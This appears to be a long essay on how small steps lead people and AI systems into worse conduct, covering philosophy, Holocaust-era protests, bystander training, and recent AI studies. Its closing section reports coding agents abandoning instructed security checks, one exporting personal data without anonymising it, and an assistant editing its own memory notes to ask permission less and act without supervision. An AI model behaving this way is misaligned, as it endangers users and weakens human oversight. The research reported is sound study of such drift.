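Luft notes that many of the Rwandans who went from killing to rescuing did not survive the genocide, so researchers know about them only from other people's accounts. The men who lived to give interviews were more likely to have kept killing, so their accounts probably make the change into a killer look harder to reverse than it was.

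## Can small steps carry a caring agent past its own limits?

A man who would never agree to kill may agree to something slightly harsh, and then to something slightly harsher. If he compares each act only with the one before, he may never find one that seems bad enough to refuse, even though he would have refused the last one at the start. Either his values stay the same while the small harms add up, or his values change with his acts, as Staub believed. Philosophers have mostly studied agents whose values stay the same, and have found that even these agents can go too far.

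### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a man who wears a medical device that passes electric current through his body. In the 1994 reprint, the device has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000, and the man can't feel any difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may turn the dial up by one setting and collect $10,000, but he may never turn it back. He can try all the settings before he decides, so he knows that the high ones are agonising and that he would give up his whole fortune to escape them.

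Every week he seems to have a good reason to go up, because he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. If he goes up every week, he ends up with ten million dollars and in agony. He prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes these preferences as stable but intransitive, meaning that they never change but run in a circle. Quinn thought most of us are in a similar position. For example, one more bite of food won't make us look fatter, but a great many bites will.

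One reply is that some of the steps must not be worth taking. If the pain of all thousand steps outweighs all the money, and the steps add up, then the pain of the average step outweighs its money. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy argued that the man could find evidence of this. If he tried each setting many times and described how it felt, he might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. He should then conclude that the higher setting probably hurts a little more, and at some point the money will no longer be worth the added pain.

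Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, objected that this gives too much weight to the single step. They imagined that scientists offer Barry, who has chronic back pain, $100,000 to take one injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse, and will never offer him another. However bad his back already is, it would be odd to say that he must refuse. They also argued that if each cigarette carries the same small chance of causing cancer, every decision to smoke is the same, so a theory that judges each one separately must recommend either every cigarette or none. But smoking a few and then giving up seems sensible.

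Their own answer relies on what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. Reading one more newspaper article never prevents anyone from finishing a book, but always reading one more does. An author therefore has to work often enough, but not at any particular moment. Similarly, the self-torturer wants both money and a life fairly free of pain. He has to stop at some acceptable point, and any such point will do, even though one more step would still look like a gain. On this view, a pattern of acts can be irrational even if no single act in it is.

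The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that the man should choose a stopping point in advance, say 25, and keep to it, because if he abandons the plan there, he can expect to continue to the end and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman replied that someone who plans to stop at 25 and stops at 26 has done nothing irrational, since he is richer and feels no different. That is true, but having just broken his only resolution, he has less reason to trust the next one.

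Philosophers broadly agree that the self-torturer should stop before he reaches agony, but the theoretical dispute remains open. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, examined when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argued that the appeal to vague projects fails even for the self-torturer. He also warned that this appeal can't overturn the standard theory of choice if such projects are only examples of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to make the difference between a heap and no heap.

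The puzzle of the self-torturer only partly fits atrocity, because the self-torturer gets both the money and the pain and so is entitled to trade one for the other. When a guard beats a prisoner, the guard gets his superiors' approval while the prisoner gets the pain. It makes sense for a person to smoke now and then if he stops in time, but a prisoner can object to the first blow, whatever it leads to.

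The self-torturer also wants to go back, but Lieutenant Gnade, who learned to enjoy killing, apparently did not. Bratman's advice depends on regret that the agent can foresee, and an agent whose values change along the way may never feel any regret.

Tenenbaum and Raffman also described a self-torturer with amnesia, who forgets the earlier steps and has no reason to expect more of them. Each of his choices seems reasonable, yet he ends in the same agony. An official who takes over a post halfway through a persecution is in a similar position, because he took none of the earlier steps and may think only about the next measure.

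### How one law can lead to another

In a society, different people take different steps. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh defined a slippery slope as a situation where a decision you might favour makes it materially more likely that others will later do something you oppose. He left aside cases where people fear they will change their own minds.

Volokh's main example was whether registering guns could lead to confiscating them. With a register, the police would know where the guns are, which would make confiscation cheaper. Under American law, the register might also give them grounds to search the owners' homes. He found these two routes the most plausible in this case, and neither requires anyone to change their mind about guns. Registration might also discourage people from buying guns, leaving fewer voters to oppose a ban, or it might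 give gun control campaigners momentum.

Other mechanisms do depend on how people think. Someone who knows nothing about peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, may reasonably infer from Congress's ban that it is dangerous. People can come to accept the reasoning behind a law because it was passed, which makes the next law easier to pass. Volokh expected this mostly where people have no strong views, trust the lawmakers and find the subject complicated. People also tend to ignore small changes. Few voters would fight a ban on one rare type of rifle, those who did might look like extremists, and journalists have little interest in the sixth or seventh step of a series.

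Several of these mechanisms probably operated in Nazi Germany. The questionnaires about civil servants' grandparents and the legal definition of a Jew made later measures easier to administer, whatever the officials felt. A German who trusted the state could take the Nuremberg Laws as evidence that Jews were a danger. Anyone who protested about a minor regulation risked looking like a fanatic as well as being arrested.

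Volokh acknowledged that a first step can also alarm people and make the next one less likely, and that it is usually hard to tell whether one law caused another or whether both came from some wider change. The German sequence presents the same difficulty. He thought slippery slopes would be unlikely if voters were fully rational, had unlimited time, and liked policies less the further they were from a single favourite. A policy they rejected yesterday would then be just as unpopular tomorrow. So a society can slide because its members are busy and poorly informed, without any of them becoming crueller.

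### A model of a moving norm

Staub claimed that the agent's own standards shift. A simple model can show what would follow if he was right. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

Let 0 stand for a harmless act and 100 for murder. The agent starts with a norm of 0 and accepts any act up to 10 points above its current norm. After each act, the norm moves halfway to what the agent has just done. The agent first accepts an act of 10, which moves its norm to 5. It then accepts 15, which moves the norm to 10, and then 20. The largest acceptable act rises by 5 each time and reaches 100 at the nineteenth act, although the agent would have refused anything above 10 at the start.

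Now suppose that the norm also recovers, falling at each step by a tenth of its value before the act. This hardly matters at first, but when the norm reaches 50, the fall of 5 cancels the rise of 5, and the acts level off at 60.

Finally, suppose the norm doesn't recover but the agent has a fixed limit of 30. The agent accepts acts of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, and refuses the sixth, which would be 35.

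| Act | Largest harm accepted, no protection | With recovery | With a fixed limit of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5th | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| 10th | 55 | 41 | 30 |
| 19th | 100 | 52 | 30 |

With recovery, the acts approach a level of 10 × (1 + 0.5/0.1), or 60, where 0.5 is how far the norm adapts and 0.1 is how far it recovers. This level depends heavily on the rate of recovery. If the norm recovers by a fifth at each step, the acts level off at 35. If it recovers by only a twentieth, they pass 100 at the forty-sixth act. Recovery also takes time, so if the norm recovers by a tenth every day, an agent who acts once a week will level off below 20, while one who acts daily will approach 60. A rapid series of steps is therefore more dangerous in this model than a slow one.

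The fixed limit is more reliable, but it only prevents acts worse than 30, and the agent may keep doing acts of 30 indefinitely. It also has to stay fixed, because if the agent allows itself an exception of 5 points each time it reaches the limit, the series continues as if there were no limit.

The model assumes that norms follow conduct, so it can't be evidence that they do. In the experiments on gradual cheating, people who ended up lying constantly still condemned lying. The model also assumes that someone keeps offering acts that are only slightly worse, but the policemen at Józefów went almost directly to 100.

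### Care that rests on feeling

Sympathy and disgust can work like recovery in the model, pulling a person back after he has done harm. Some evidence suggests they protect people. Observers who imagined themselves in a victim's place tended not to look down on her, and some Rwandan killers spared Tutsis they knew.

But these feelings can fade. Eichmann's revulsion faded, and much of the policemen's distress after Józefów apparently did too. If recovery in the model weakened a little with every act, the ceiling would keep rising.

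A person's distress at someone else's suffering can also become mainly about himself. In 1981, Daniel Batson and his colleagues had students watch a woman called Elaine apparently receive painful shocks, then offered them the chance to take her place. Those who thought Elaine was much like them usually agreed, even if they were free to leave. Among those who thought she was unlike them, most agreed if they would otherwise have to keep watching, but fewer than one in five did if they could leave. These students seem to have wanted relief from their own discomfort, which they could get as easily by leaving as by helping. Each group had only eleven students, but the difference between concern for a victim and concern for oneself matters for perpetrators. Arendt thought Himmler exploited it by encouraging killers to pity themselves for the terrible things they had to see in the course of duty.

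People can also stop sympathizing with a victim altogether, as the students who came to dislike the person they had shocked seem to have done. Sympathy then gives the least protection to the people the agent has already hurt, who need it most.

### Care that rests on rules

A rule doesn't depend on whether the victim is likeable or how the agent feels that day. It also lets the agent compare an act with something other than the previous act. That may be why more of Milgram's participants stopped when the learner asked to be released than when he screamed.

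A firm rule may make it safer to be flexible about small things. Volokh argued that a constitutional right to own guns or have an abortion lets voters accept modest restrictions without worrying that they will lead to a ban, since the courts would stop one. Similarly, an agent who can trust himself never to go above 30 has less to fear from an act of 10.

But people have to interpret rules, and they usually justify what they do. Rizzo and Whitman (2003) argued in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* that slippery slopes in law and ethics therefore involve justifications as well as actions. An official who accepts that the good of the nation justifies dismissing a man from his job has accepted a reason that could also justify deporting him. Volokh described how this can happen in court. If a law bans religious epithets, a judge may have to decide whether "Bible-thumper" is one. Either answer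 will seem reasonable to most observers, so few will complain, and later judges may treat the decision as a guide to the next borderline case.

Valuing morality highly may make people less receptive to excuses. Mulder and van Dijk measured people's moral identity, which is how important it is to them to have traits such as being caring, fair and honest. From three experiments, they concluded that writing excuses for past misconduct led to more misconduct mainly among people with a weaker moral identity. In the first experiment, however, this pattern was not statistically significant, and moral identity by itself made no reliable difference to how much people intended to overclaim.

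They also described a study by Karl Aquino and his colleagues, who asked American students about the abuse at Abu Ghraib. Students who agreed more with justifications for the abuse felt less bad about it, but only if their moral identity was weak. The study was correlational and concerned other people's misconduct. According to other research that Mulder and van Dijk cite, people with a strong moral identity are more likely to make up for a past wrong, which would be a form of recovery. But such people have also been willing to deceive others in a negotiation when the setting made them think about money.

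A rule fails worst when it turns into its opposite. In October 1943, Himmler told SS officers in Posen that they had a moral right, and a duty to their people, to kill the Jews, but no right to take even a cigarette from them for personal gain. The rule against theft had survived, while the rule against killing had become a duty to kill. Himmler also complained that every German seemed to know one decent Jew who ought to be spared.

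Following a rule made Eichmann less merciful, and someone with no principles might have helped more people. He claimed to have lived by Kant's moral philosophy, and Arendt reported that he was apologetic about having helped a half-Jewish cousin and a Jewish couple from Vienna.

Rescuers had both kinds of protection. Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed more than four hundred people who had saved Jews and sorted them by what had first moved them to help. A little over a third had responded to the victims' suffering. About half had followed the expectations of a group they belonged to, such as a church, and about one in ten had acted on their own principles. To tell which motive is most reliable, we would also need to know how many people with each motive did nothing.

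It is probably best for an agent to have both rules and pity, since they tend to fail in different ways. A rule can still restrain a guard on a day when he feels nothing for the prisoner, and pity can help him see that a rule has become monstrous. But both can fail once a society has excluded a group from moral concern.

### Steps toward greater care

If people change through what they do, small steps can also make them better. Staub thought this had happened to Schindler, who began by doing small favours for his Jewish workers. The model describes this equally well if the scale measures what an agent will give up for others. After eighteen steps of increasing generosity, the agent would accept a sacrifice it would have thought absurd at first. If its limit had stayed fixed at 30, the agent would have stopped after the fifth step.

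Staub hoped that whole societies could change in this way, and in the last chapter of his 1989 book he wrote about steps along a "continuum of benevolence". His experiments with children gave him some reason for this hope. Schindler is weaker evidence, because many accounts of his change emphasise the violent clearing of the Kraków ghetto in 1943. If that was the turning point, he changed because of what he saw others do, and his own small favours may have mattered less.

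Still, it would be a mistake to want an agent whose conduct could never change its values. Such an agent would be safe from corruption, but it would also keep whatever prejudices it started with.

### Telling corruption from moral learning

Corruption and moral learning can feel the same to the person who is changing. In 1939, Schindler might have thought the man he became in 1944 was a fool. When Gnade hurried his men home from Minsk, he would probably have been horrified by what he later enjoyed. Both men seem to have approved of what they became, so an agent can't judge the change by whether he now approves of it. He can't simply defer to his earlier self either, because that would have kept Schindler a profiteer.

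A caring agent can ask how he came to change his mind. Mulder and van Dijk told people to write excuses whether or not they believed them, and writing the excuses still made people more inclined to overclaim. An argument the agent had a motive to find therefore deserves extra suspicion, especially if he found it after the act. A change that requires him to give something up is less suspicious, but sacrifice proves little by itself, because the SS also admired men who overcame their own reluctance.

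It helps more to ask who is harmed, and whether the agent still listens to them. Schindler learned more about his workers as he changed, while perpetrators usually come to know less about their victims as individuals, or stop caring about what they know. An agent who has to avoid his victims to keep his new opinion of them has good reason to doubt that opinion. A judge who sends a guilty man to prison may not convince him that the sentence is fair, but the judge can hear his objections and answer them in public.

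He should also look at the whole series of acts, as Tenenbaum and Raffman recommend for the self-torturer. That means asking whether he would accept the next act if it were the first, and where he will end up if he keeps giving the same answer. It would help to write down beforehand what he would refuse to do and why. He could still revise the list later, but he should need much stronger reasons to remove someone's protection than to extend it, because he may not be able to undo the harm if he is wrong.

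The agent can also ask for the judgment of someone who hasn't taken the same steps. A stranger who walks into the room when the shocks have reached 300 volts has no earlier shocks to justify. But such a person is hard to find when a whole society has taken the same steps, and the people who objected early may already be in prison or abroad.

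## What stops the progression?

When a persecution begins, most bystanders have not yet harmed anyone and so have nothing to justify. Staub thought they could do more than anyone else to stop it if they acted early.

### Why early opposition should work best

Perpetrators watch how other people react, and Staub argued that the passivity of witnesses helps perpetrators believe that what they are doing is right. A colleague who objects takes away some of that support and draws attention back to the victim. Other bystanders find it harder to ignore a dismissed neighbour when somebody keeps mentioning that person by name.

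Opposition should have more effect early on, when perpetrators have less to justify and can still back down without admitting to a crime. They have not yet built offices full of people whose jobs depend on the persecution. Protesting is also safer then.

Protest also seems least necessary at this point. As Volokh pointed out, people who fight a small measure can look like extremists. Many will wait until the harm is bad enough to justify the risk of protesting, but by then the risk has grown.

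One version of Milgram's experiment suggests that later opposition can also stop the progression. Two actors played fellow teachers, and one refused to continue at 150 volts and the other at 210. Only 4 of the 40 participants then went to 450 volts, compared with 26 of 40 in the best-known version. Most of those who stopped had already given ten or more shocks. But they had been giving shocks for less than an hour, and nobody punished the actors for refusing.

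### When silence looks like agreement

Suppose ten officials discuss a plan to dismiss their Jewish colleagues, and seven of them privately dislike it. Each of the seven waits to see what the others will do. Nobody objects, so each concludes that he is almost alone, and the plan goes through. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group reject something but wrongly believe that most of the others accept it. A single objection from one of the seven could make a large difference, because the other six would learn that someone else disliked the plan too.

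In 1968, Bibb Latané and John Darley showed how strongly other people's calm can affect us. They had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only three of eight groups. If each had been as likely to report it as a student alone, someone would have done so in about 98% of groups. Many who didn't report it had decided the smoke was harmless.

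Witnesses to persecution usually know that the victim is suffering, but they may misjudge whether other people approve. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott examined a similar mistake in Saudi Arabia in a 2020 study. Most of the young married men they surveyed thought women should be free to work outside the home, but they underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told half of them the true figure. Of these men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. The psychologist Catherine Sanderson applies the idea to sexual assault in PBS News' *The misperception that keeps bystanders from intervening and how to short‑circuit it* (2026), arguing that people may accept bad behaviour because they overestimate how acceptable their peers find it.

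Correcting people's beliefs about what their neighbours think helps only if those beliefs are wrong. If Goldhagen was right that most Germans wanted the Jews gone, their silence was a fair sign of what they thought. People may also know that their neighbours agree with them and still keep quiet because they fear the police.

### The bishop of Münster

The most famous protest in Nazi Germany was against the killing of disabled people. Relatives had objected from early on. *Nazi Medicine*, from the Austrian resistance archive DÖW, mentions Anna Wödl, who fought to save her six-year-old son Alfred. Staff at the Spiegelgrund clinic in Vienna killed him in February 1941. Two Protestant clergymen, Paul Braune and Friedrich von Bodelschwingh, had protested to officials in 1940, and the Gestapo jailed Braune for several weeks.

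Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, protested publicly in a sermon on 3 August 1941 (*Excerpt from Bishop von Galen's Sermon*; von Galen, 1941). He told the congregation that a first group of patients had left a nearby mental hospital that week and that he expected them to be killed. German law required anyone who knew of a planned murder to report it, so he had reported this one to the prosecutor and the police, but had heard of no action by either. He also explained that the killers hid the murders by moving patients far from home, inventing a cause of death and cremating the body at once.

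He then argued that the killing would spread. If the state could kill "unproductive" people, he said, "woe betide us all when we become old and frail", according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Bishop Condemns the Killing of People with Disabilities*. This slippery slope argument gave his listeners a reason to fear for themselves and their parents. Facing History & Ourselves' *Protesting Medical Killing* describes how priests read the sermon from other pulpits and British aircraft dropped copies over Germany. On 24 August, Hitler ordered T4 to stop.

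Officials' letters published with von Galen's sermon show how they weighed the risk of punishing him. One propaganda official wanted to hang the bishop. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, worried that the regime would then lose the support of Münster, and perhaps all of Westphalia, for the rest of the war. He preferred to take revenge later. The regime left von Galen alone, but in 1943 it beheaded three Catholic priests and a Lutheran pastor in Lübeck who had circulated his sermons.

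Hitler's halt to the T4 gassings after public protest is good evidence that even a dictatorship at war may take account of public disapproval, but weaker evidence that the protest caused the halt. In October 1939, T4's planners had estimated that about one German in a thousand would qualify for killing, or 65,000 to 70,000 people. The program had just passed that number when Hitler stopped the gassing, so he may have stopped it partly because the target had been met. The protest also came late by Staub's standards, when most of T4's intended victims were already dead.

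After the Nazis halted the T4 program, doctors and nurses went on murdering patients less visibly. In all, the Nazis killed at least 250,000 disabled people. The halt also freed T4 staff to work at the Belzec death camp.

Von Galen's concern had limits too. Six weeks after the sermon, he wrote a letter endorsing Hitler's war against "Judeo-Bolshevism". The murdered patients came from families throughout Germany, including families who worshipped in his cathedral. By 1941, most Germans had little contact with Jews, and no German bishop preached a comparable sermon in defense of Jews.

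### Denmark and Bulgaria

Germany occupied Denmark in April 1940 but left the Danish government in office, and Danish ministers refused to introduce anti-Jewish laws. The Germans took direct control in August 1943 and planned to arrest the country's Jews on the night of 1 October. Georg Duckwitz, a German diplomat, warned Danish politicians. Over the next few weeks, Danes hid about 7,200 Jews and ferried them to Sweden. The Germans caught about 470 others and sent them to the Theresienstadt ghetto, where most survived, partly because Danish officials kept asking about their welfare.

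Arendt thought open resistance in Denmark had shaken the German officials' certainty, much as Staub would expect. But the Danes also had advantages. Sweden was a few miles away and offered refuge, Denmark had few Jews to move, and Germany wanted Danish food and a quiet occupation.

Norway was also close to neutral Sweden and had even fewer Jews than Denmark. But its collaborationist government registered Jews, and Norwegian police arrested them. The Norwegian bishops protested in November 1942, about two weeks before the largest transport sailed. The Germans deported more than 750 people from Norway, and nearly all died. Sweden's nearness therefore can't fully explain the Danish rescue. The comparison fits Staub's view that protest works better before officials have set up a system of persecution, although the deportations from Norway also came a year before the Danish rescue, when Germany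 still seemed likely to win the war.

Bulgaria was Germany's ally and had passed its own anti-Jewish law, over the objections of writers, lawyers and the Orthodox Church. In February 1943, its government agreed to hand over 20,000 Jews. Police began with more than 11,000 in Thrace and Macedonia, which Bulgaria had occupied, and almost all of them died at Treblinka. When news spread that Jews in Bulgaria itself were next, Dimitar Peshev, the deputy speaker of parliament, pressed the interior minister to suspend the deportation. Forty-two other deputies signed his letter of protest, and two leading bishops also intervened. About 48,000 Jews stayed in the country and survived, although the government expelled those in Sofia to the provinces.

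Peshev had voted for the anti-Jewish law himself, but he still refused to take a later step. Protest was only one reason for the outcome. Germany had just lost the battle of Stalingrad, and Bulgarian ministers had begun to think about how the victors would treat them. They also commanded their own police, unlike the Danes by October 1943. The Jews of Thrace and Macedonia had no Bulgarian citizenship and few defenders in Sofia, and the government sent them to their deaths.

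Early protest sometimes failed. In February 1941, well before the deportations to the death camps began, workers in Amsterdam went on strike after German police seized several hundred Jewish men there. The Germans crushed the strike within days, killing nine people, and about three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust.

### Where people protest

We can't tell from these cases how much protest usually achieves, because people tend to speak out where they expect to survive it. The Danes faced a milder occupation than the Poles, who risked death for hiding a Jew. If people protest mainly where rulers are already inclined to give way, countries with protests will have fewer killings even if no protest ever changed a ruler's mind. The opposite bias is also possible, since an especially brutal measure may provoke protests that have little chance of success.

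The cases that would best support Staub are also the hardest to find. If neighbours shame a shopkeeper into keeping his Jewish employee, or a minister drops a discriminatory bill after a few angry letters, there may be nothing for a historian to notice. Even if someone recorded it, we couldn't tell whether anything worse would have followed.

Staub's more recent examples have similar problems. In Kenya in 2008, violence broke out after a disputed election, and Kofi Annan, foreign ministers and neighbouring presidents quickly got the rivals to share power. In Macedonia in 2001, peacekeepers separated Albanian fighters from government forces. Journalists from different ethnic groups had also been writing articles together about families' everyday lives and publishing them in each group's newspapers. Both countries avoided mass killing, but they might have done so without these efforts. In Macedonia,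 too many things also happened at once to tell which helped.

### A radio drama in Rwanda

An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by deciding at random who gets the intervention. A researcher used this method to test *Musekeweya*, or "New Dawn", a Rwandan radio soap opera that Staub helped develop. In it, two villages fall out over land and government favours, and one attacks the other. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth movement for peace. The characters also explain some of Staub's ideas, including that violence builds gradually and that bystanders matter.

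In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009) matched twelve communities in pairs. In each pair, she randomly assigned one community to hear New Dawn and the other a soap opera about health. Forty adults in each community, 480 in all, met monthly for a year and listened to four episodes each time.

New Dawn hardly changed what its listeners believed. Both they and the comparison group already agreed strongly that mass violence grows out of small acts. Both groups agreed less that bystanders share responsibility for evil, which left room for the programme to persuade listeners, but their agreement averaged 3.11 on a four-point scale, against 3.21 in the comparison group. Nearly a quarter of all participants rejected the idea that bystanders share responsibility. Many of them described a time during the genocide when they had been unarmed and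 could not have stopped a group of armed killers. New Dawn listeners were also more likely than the comparison group to blame violence on "evil people", a view the programme had tried to refute.

Their views of how Rwandans should behave did change. They were more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree, and less likely to say they would advise their children to marry within their own group. Someone with a 50% chance of giving that advice would have had about a 40% chance after a year of New Dawn. Paluck counted these answers as perceptions of social norms, though "we should speak up" could just as well be a personal belief.

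Some of the change showed in public. In private interviews, both groups said there was mistrust in their community. In front of their neighbours, the health listeners flatly denied it in 39% of their comments on the subject, compared with 7% for the New Dawn listeners. Public denial like this keeps pluralistic ignorance going.

At the end of the year, Paluck gave each community a stereo and watched people decide how to share it. Somebody usually proposed handing it to the local authorities. At least one person disagreed in five of the six New Dawn communities, but in only one of the six others. Paluck reported this as statistically significant, but only four of the six pairs of communities differed in the amount of dissent. If the programme had no effect, all four would still differ in the same direction by chance about one time in eight.

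The experiment suggests that people may become more willing to dissent even if they have not first accepted a theory about genocide. But arguing over a stereo is much safer than defying a militia, and the study did not measure violence.

### Training police officers to intervene

In 1991, several Los Angeles police officers beat a motorist, Rodney King, while others watched. Staub then designed a course to teach California police to stop colleagues from doing harm. New Orleans adopted a version called EPIC ("Ethical Policing Is Courageous"). The program presents intervention as loyalty, since an officer who restrains a colleague may save that colleague's career. In an interview with Oscar Tollast, *This Is How One Man Has Spent His Life Studying the Roots*, Staub described an officer who was getting angry at someone abusing her. A colleague stepped in front of her and said "EPIC, EPIC", and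 she repeated it and moved back.

Staub also said that complaints about the police in New Orleans had almost disappeared. But the city was carrying out many other reforms under a court-supervised agreement, so the course may not have caused the drop.

After Baltimore trained its officers between November 2020 and April 2021, they reported feeling more confident and more willing to intervene. The Police Foundation's *Part 2*, an evaluation using monthly data from 2017 to 2021, found no sign that the training reduced complaints or the use of force beyond existing trends. The pandemic and the protests after George Floyd's murder happened at almost the same time as the training and could have hidden an effect.

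The largest evaluation comes from New Jersey, which required more than 31,000 officers to take a course in calming confrontations as well as Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement (ABLE), an eight-hour course based on EPIC. *Evaluating the Implementation and Impact of Statewide Use of Force Reform* (Isaza, 2025) reported that officers' attitudes toward intervening improved, as did their own estimates of how likely they were to intervene.

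*Examining Police Reforms in New Jersey* (Corsaro, Isaza and colleagues, 2025) compared police agencies' use of force before and after they completed Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement (ABLE) training, which they finished at different times. It found no significant change in total use of force after six, nine or twelve months. Agencies in counties that followed the ABLE course more closely reported less force, but only where force was already rare. Reports of force rose by about 9.5% between 2021 and 2024, but arrests and serious offences also rose.

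These results don't show that the training is useless. Three quarters of the agencies used force so seldom that a real improvement would have been nearly impossible to detect. The reports also include justified force, so an officer who stops a colleague from adding a few needless blows to a lawful arrest might not change the count. Complaints aren't a much better measure, because investigators upheld only 19 of 2,504 complaints of improper force over three years.

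In New Jersey, attitudes changed without a measurable change in behaviour, whereas in Rwanda people seem to have behaved differently while most of their beliefs stayed the same. Officers who say they would intervene may still hesitate when a senior colleague loses his temper. Georgetown University's *Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement (ABLE) Project* describes a trial that randomly assigns groups of officers to take the ABLE course or not, and compares their use of force and the complaints against them. More than 400 agencies have adopted ABLE, but the researchers have not yet reported the trial's results.

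## Do AI systems drift in the same way?

A language model's behaviour can change in two ways. Training changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. After training the weights stay fixed, but the model's behaviour can still change during a conversation, because it reads everything in the conversation so far, including its own replies, before it produces the next one. Engineers call this text its context. Many AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, also save notes that they read in later conversations.

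*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) suggests that a feedback loop can develop in which a system relies more and more on its earlier guesses about a user and less on the user's latest request. Yao offers no data, but the idea is similar to learning by doing, since what the model has already done affects what it does next.

If an agent misbehaves only because of text in its context, deleting that text should restore its earlier behaviour. A change in the weights is closer to what Staub described, because it would remain after the situation had ended.

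In either case, the theory also requires escalation, and an agent that copies the same cheat ten times has not escalated. As in the experiments on people, to show that the milder wrongs contributed to the worst one, researchers would need to compare the agent with similar agents that got the chance to do the worst act straight away.

### Coding agents that stop following instructions

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve programming tasks in a row, with a standing instruction to favour one value over another. One instruction, for example, was to save time by not rechecking a user's login before sensitive operations. In some experiments, the code contained comments opposing the instruction, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice that auditors had found a critical problem. The researchers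 tested three models and ran each experiment ten times.

With these comments present, GPT-5 mini followed the instruction about logins at first but by the ninth task was breaking it in every run. The tasks came in random order, so the change wasn't due to later tasks being harder. Over time, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also became less likely to write passwords directly into the code, a convenient but insecure practice.

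The agents did drift, but mostly in a direction Staub would have welcomed, because they broke instructions to do something risky and rarely broke instructions to be careful. The exception was Grok Code Fast 1, which sometimes exported personal data without anonymising it when the code included comments that anonymised data was less useful.

Each violation was about as serious as the last, so the agents did not escalate. The cause of the drift is also unclear, and Saebo and colleagues did little causal analysis. By the ninth task, an agent had read many more arguments against the instruction, and its context also contained its own earlier violations. Testing a fresh agent that had read all the comments but started with the ninth task would help separate these two explanations.

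The length of a conversation probably doesn't cause drift by itself. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) reports that models scored 0.78 on a set of tasks when they got the whole request at once, 0.73 when neutral confirmations stretched out the conversation, and 0.47 when the user kept changing the request over the same number of turns. These scores measure task performance, not values, but they suggest that the content of a conversation matters more than its length.

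### Assistants that save the wrong lesson

Suppose a user has a busy week and tells an AI assistant to send a few routine emails without asking first. The assistant might save this as a general rule and later send much more important messages without asking.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, tested whether this happens with OpenClaw, a personal assistant that keeps its notes in files. They wrote 70 everyday conversations of 24 turns each, with no malicious requests, and ran them with four models. They then scored the changes in the assistant's notes, giving higher scores to changes that made the assistant less likely to ask permission, more willing to use powerful tools, or freer to act without supervision. The worst possible changes to one important file would score 9. The conversations averaged between 3.9 and 6.7, depending on the model.

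This resembles the slippery slopes that Volokh described, where one decision makes a later one easier without anyone's values changing. The model's weights stay the same, but the notes now permit more. The score describes the notes, not what the assistant went on to do. Xu and colleagues checked it against the judgment of seven people. It caught 87% of the changes that most of the seven considered risky, but it also flagged many that they considered minor. Conversations based on real users' chats produced lower scores than the invented ones, but still led to some risky changes.

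The researchers also made versions of each conversation that contained one malicious instruction. On average, these did about as much damage as the everyday conversations. But each version also included the entire everyday conversation, so the experiment didn't compare gradual change with a sudden push, and we can't tell from it what a single malicious instruction would have done by itself.

### Values that fade during a conversation

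Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, told models to favour one value and had another model play a user who sometimes pushed against it. Over ten turns, they used the first model's internal activity to estimate how strongly it expressed each value. In one condition, the instructions favoured personal independence while the user favoured security.

Only one of the three models drifted gradually. The larger of two Llama models declined steadily from 1.13 to 0.40 on the researchers' scale of preference for independence, while the smaller one stayed between 0.55 and 0.83. Qwen3-14B started with a strong preference for independence, at 2.10, but fell below 0.4 by the second turn and stayed there. When the model and the user favoured opposing values, the value the model had favoured before any instructions prevailed in 39 of 48 comparisons.

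*VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports the same tendency to return to a default over 100 turns. Researchers told a model at the start to express either more benevolence or less, and both instructions gradually lost their effect. One possible reason, described in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that the original instruction makes up a shrinking share of what the model is reading.

These models moved back toward where they had started, which is almost the opposite of what Staub described. In the numerical model of moving norms, this would count as recovery. This return is reassuring if the default is good and someone has told the model to be callous, but it is a problem if the instruction was there to keep the model safe.

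Some models hardly drift at all. In the simulated societies of *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), only 1.9% of the characters played by GPT-4o changed their values by the stricter of two measures, compared with 6.4% for the least stable model. But disagreement does seem to fade. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found that when models talked to each other, a measure of agreement rose from 0.28 in the first few turns to 0.69 by the end, while rebuttal fell from 0.16 to 0.06. This could make groups of agents worse over time at catching one another's mistakes.

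### Does GPT-4o justify itself?

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, repeated the classic dissonance experiment on GPT-4o. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or about a neutral subject, and then asked it to rate him, ignoring the essay and answering from its broad knowledge. In the main experiment of 900 runs, they ordered GPT-4o to write some of the essays. For the others, they said it could choose which side to take but that one side would be more useful to them.

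| | Change in rating when ordered to write | Change when told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Essay for Putin | 2.0 standard deviations more favourable | 2.7 more favourable |
| Essay against Putin | 1.4 less favourable | 1.8 less favourable |

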